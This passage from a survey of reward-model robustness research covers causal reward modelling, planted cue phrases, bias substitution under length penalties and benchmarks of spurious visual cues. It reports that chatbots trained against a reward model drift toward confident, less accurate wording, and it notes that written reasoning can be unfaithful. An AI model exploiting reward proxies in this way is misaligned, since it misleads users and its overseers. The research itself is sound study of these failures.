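3. The program takes pairs of answers, both original and rewritten, and attaches them to an unrelated question. It labels these pairs as ties.
4. An ordinary reward model scores the new pairs, and the developer keeps those on which it is wrong or unsure.
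5. The final reward model trains on the original pairs and the new ones together.

Suppose a user asks how much of a painkiller is safe. One answer gives the limit and warns that cold remedies may contain the same drug. A second version leaves out the warning, and the reward model learns to score it lower. The program then pairs both answers with a question about planting tomatoes, where the reward model has to score them equally. A model that had only learned to score longer or more cautious answers higher would fail this second test, because it would still favor the answer with the warning.

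For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores and σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + exp(−Δ)). The loss is smallest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

Srivastava and colleagues trained Crome on a public collection of preferences, using Gemini 2.0 Flash to write the new answers. They compared it with an ordinary reward model and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. They used RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better, which has a separate section on harm. The table gives the accuracy of models built on Gemma-2-9B, in two designs.

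| Design and test | Ordinary | RRM | Crome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compares two answers directly, all sections | 81.2% | 82.5% | 87.8% |
| Compares two answers directly, safety | 77.5% | 74.7% | 87.1% |
| Scores each answer separately, all sections | 79.1% | 83.5% | 85.5% |
| Scores each answer separately, safety | 69.3% | 73.1% | 84.1% |

In the first design, Crome cut errors on safety by more than 40%. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of several answers to harmful and harmless requests. The answers chosen with Crome complied with harmful requests less often than those chosen with either of the other reward models, while the refusal rate for harmless requests was similar.

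Some of this gain may come from information about harm that the teacher model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, passes on through its rewrites. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B wrote them, the gain on safety shrank from 9.7 points to 7.4. That is still a good result, but Gemma-3-27B was three times the size of the model it taught, so it could also have passed on extra information. A control in which the same teacher wrote ordinary extra examples, without isolating any attribute, would separate the effect of the causal method from that of the extra information.

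The evidence for robustness is weaker than the accuracy figures suggest. Srivastava and colleagues tested the reward models on 23 alterations that preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and irrelevant text. In the first design, Crome beat its rivals on 21 of them. But its accuracy fell 19.8% from its RewardBench level, compared with 21.5% for RRM. Crome did better on the altered answers mostly because it was already more accurate on the unaltered ones, a pattern also seen in benchmarks of natural shifts.

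The paper supports the method with a theorem in which the error depends on the number of spurious attributes only through its logarithm. With five causes, going from 100 spurious attributes to 10,000 would roughly double the number of examples needed. The proof assumes that changing a cause never changes a spurious attribute. Real rewrites regularly violate this assumption, since a clearer answer is often longer. Srivastava and colleagues introduced the tie pairs partly for this reason.

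The method makes two further assumptions that matter for harm. The first is that the link from the causes to the right score would stay the same with different raters, which the two forums that disagree about a slur call into question. The second is that two answers irrelevant to the question should tie. This makes less sense if one of them contains instructions for making a poison, which are dangerous even in reply to a question about tomatoes. The safety scores suggest that these ties did little damage overall, but a developer would be wise to leave such pairs out.

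### A cause of helpfulness that misleads about harm

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* by Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) treats the user's intention as the cause that should matter. Their method, CARP, trains a program to reconstruct a numerical summary of the question from the answer alone. Four answers to the same question differ in length and tone but share the content that the question called for, so the program learns to rely on that content. A large reconstruction error suggests that the answer is off topic, and CARP uses this error to adjust the reward model's training.

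On RewardBench, this raised the overall accuracy of a 9-billion-parameter model from 83.2% to 86.8%, but lowered its safety accuracy from 89.7% to 88.2%. In a 2-billion-parameter model, safety accuracy fell from 83.2% to 79.1%. RRM lowered safety accuracy further, to 81.0% and 68.9% respectively.

Lu and colleagues' explanation for CARP is that when someone asks how to build a bomb, the harmful answer fits the intention best and a refusal looks off topic. They reduced the problem by switching off the adjustment for the most extreme 7% of training pairs, but some of the loss remained.

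Here the method found roughly the features it was designed to find, but safety still suffered. Following a request faithfully causes an answer to be helpful, and for a minority of requests it also causes the answer to be harmful. A developer who keeps "the causal features" therefore has to specify which judgment they cause, such as helpfulness or harmfulness. An overall score can hide the loss of safety because safety is only one part of the score.

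### Harm judgments on unfamiliar data

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, tested what happens to such judgments when the data change. Their method, CausalRM, splits the reward model's internal representation into two parts and computes the score from the first part only. A second predictor learns to predict people's preferences from the other part, and training adjusts the representation until that predictor fails, which moves useful information into the first part. An information bottleneck, the same kind of penalty that Ahuja and colleagues added to invariant risk minimisation (IRM), limits how much information the first part can hold.

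The training data came from Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers. Yang and colleagues tested the reward models on held-out comparisons of the same kind and on PKU-SafeRLHF, a separate safety dataset. They repeated the experiment after placing "Sure, here is the response:" before 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in training. In the repeated test, the phrase appeared before 30% of both, so it didn't indicate which answer was preferred. Random guessing would identify the preferred answer half the time.

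| Reward model | Familiar harmlessness data | Same data, with the phrase | PKU-SafeRLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF, with the phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73.8% | 62.1% | 57.8% | 54.6% |
| CausalRM | 75.2% | 73.8% | 60.9% | 62.0% |

CausalRM handled the planted phrase very well but helped much less with the natural change of dataset. The ordinary model lost 16 points when moved to PKU-SafeRLHF, and CausalRM still lost 14. Some of the remaining loss may be unrelated to misleading cues, since the two datasets had different raters and may reflect different standards. Safety classifiers that check requests or answers separately also face such changes, in addition to the changes in written policy that caused trouble for GPT-5.5.

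It is also unclear how causal the method is, because unlike IRM, it doesn't compare environments. If flattery predicts the raters' choices throughout the training data, nothing in the objective marks it as a false cue, and storing it in the first part would improve the score. The bottleneck may account for much of the protection. InfoRM, an earlier method with a bottleneck but no split, lost an average of 4.0 points because of the planted phrase on familiar data, compared with 11.4 for the ordinary model and 1.7 for CausalRM.

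Yang and colleagues then trained chatbots with these reward models. On safety questions from PKU-SafeRLHF, another language model acting as judge preferred the CausalRM chatbot to the ordinary one in 57% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 13%, with the rest tied. Although InfoRM had been less affected by the planted phrase than the ordinary reward model, the model trained with it solved only 48% of familiar maths problems, compared with 68% for the one trained with the ordinary reward model. InfoRM's scores diverged sharply from the true results during training.

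### When removing one cue strengthens another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, explain why a reward model can pass its tests and still fail in this way. Misleading cues tend to occur together, so if developers suppress one, training may push the chatbot towards another.

They trained a small Llama model on one of the leading reward models and subtracted a penalty for each token (word fragment) in an answer. They compared training with no penalty, a moderate penalty and a strong one.

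| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an answer | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model expressed | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty controlled length as intended, and accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only those two measures would have thought it had succeeded. But the model became more confident and less accurate when it had to write its own answers. This isn't very surprising, because hedging takes words and reward models tend to score answers without it as confident. Flattery didn't change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure harm, but a chatbot that is wrong more often and sounds more confident is a poor source of medical advice.

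They also prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can rule this out. Suppose a corrected reward model still gives extra credit for confident wording. If a chatbot always writes with the same confidence, the extra credit is the same for all its answers and doesn't affect its training. If another chatbot sometimes hedges, training will teach it to stop. The reward model gets the same benchmark score in both cases, because the benchmark doesn't involve either chatbot. The theorem holds even if the testers know the true quality of every answer in the set.

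Rankings also omit the scale of a reward model's scores. Doubling every score preserves the rankings but has the same effect on the chatbot as halving the penalty β. Two reward models with identical accuracy on RewardBench can therefore produce different chatbots.

The proposed solution is to test a chatbot's answers after training, or the answers the reward model picks from a large sample, and to track other cues alongside quality. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and flattery, and testing with two different starting chatbots. They surveyed 30 published remedies and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere. Twelve were reported to improve answers after training or selection, but without the necessary measurements of other cues. Even complete measurements would cover only the cues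 on the list.

A published correction for length cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all the answers in one test. Within individual questions, however, all four of the leading reward models then favoured shorter answers, and for three of them this preference was stronger than their length preference before the correction, whichever direction that had been. The overall average is misleading here because a reward model's job is to rank answers to the same question, so the within-question result is the one that matters.

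### Large models and obvious distractions

The large models that write answers, and increasingly judge them, rely on misleading cues of their own. *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, whose low scores were reported earlier, offers some evidence on whether making models larger fixes this. The benchmark contains 124 kinds of misleading cue, such as an umbrella that suggests rain in a sunny picture. It starts from questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly, keeps those where a cue seemed to be responsible, and adds ten newly generated images for each.

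On the original images, every model scored below the 40.7% expected from guessing. The questions had been selected because a strong model got them wrong, so these scores make the models look worse than they are. The generated images give a fairer comparison.

| Model | Generated images with a misleading cue | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 42.6% | 73.1% |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 38.1% | 78.2% |
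| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | 42.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion parameters | 42.4% | 77.6% |
| o3 | 50.0% | 85.5% |

All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so their absolute scores are a poor guide to current systems. But within each family, the larger version did no better on the misleading images. This agrees with what Sarridis and colleagues found when two cues could mislead at once.

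Prompt instructions improved accuracy more than model size did. When the prompt told GPT-4o to describe any misleading features first and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the generated images rose from 42.9% to 58.1%, compared with 48.4% when the prompt only asked it to reason step by step. The warning lowered accuracy on ordinary images by about two points. Further training on such cues, the remedy described earlier, had a larger effect, raising a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 35.2% to 78.4% on original images with unfamiliar cues but lowering it by 14% on ordinary images.

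### Asking the same question in several contexts

If a prompt can make a model less dependent on a false cue, developers might look for invariance after training instead of during it. The December 2026 proposal by Lopez-Paz to compare a model's answers from several perspectives, mentioned earlier, has these steps:

1. Take a question.
2. Ask the model which perspectives or irrelevant factors could change its answer.
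3. Put the question again in each of those contexts, and record the reasoning as well as the answer.
4. Ask the model what stays the same across the answers, and give that as the reply. If they share nothing, the model should abstain.
5. Optionally, train the model on the question and its invariant answer.

Self-consistency, an older technique, repeatedly samples a model's answer to the same question in one context and takes a majority vote. This smooths out random variation, but a cue in the question's wording would influence every vote. Lopez-Paz varies the context, so answers that depend on the framing can differ. The answer shared across contexts may even be one to which the model assigned a low probability in each.

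He hopes that written reasoning will reveal more than the labels used in IRM. If a model calls a bird a waterbird only because the image contains water, its written reasoning can show this, provided that the reasoning is faithful to whatever produced the answer. Otherwise, the procedure compares explanations that don't reflect how the model reached its answers. For example, a moderator might condemn every post containing a slur and give a different, plausible account of the writer's hostility each time.

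Another condition is that errors in different contexts are independent. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer to a safety question 10% of the time in any single context. If the errors were independent, all three of three contexts would give that answer for only one question in a thousand. If half of the errors come from a false claim repeated throughout the training data, all three will give it at least 5% of the time, and using a hundred contexts would not lower that minimum. Lopez-Paz acknowledges that the contexts of a single model are not independent sources. He suggests consulting different models, retrieved documents or experiments, though different models may well have been trained on the same false claim.

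The result also depends on which contexts the model proposes. If none of them covers how a reclaimed slur sounds to the people it once targeted, the result won't reflect that the answer changes in that context.

Lopez-Paz reports no experiment with the procedure. The nearest evidence here comes from the prompt that warned GPT-4o about misleading features. This resembles the second step, but there was only one context and no comparison of answers. A proper trial would compare the procedure with a majority vote that uses the same amount of computation, on questions with and without misleading cues planted by the experimenters.

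For judgments of harm, such a trial should include questions whose correct answer depends on context. For example, a model asked about a safe dose might generate one answer for healthy adults and another for people with liver disease. If it keeps only what the answers share, its final answer might be that large overdoses are dangerous. This is true in every context, but it omits the lower limit that a patient with liver disease needs.
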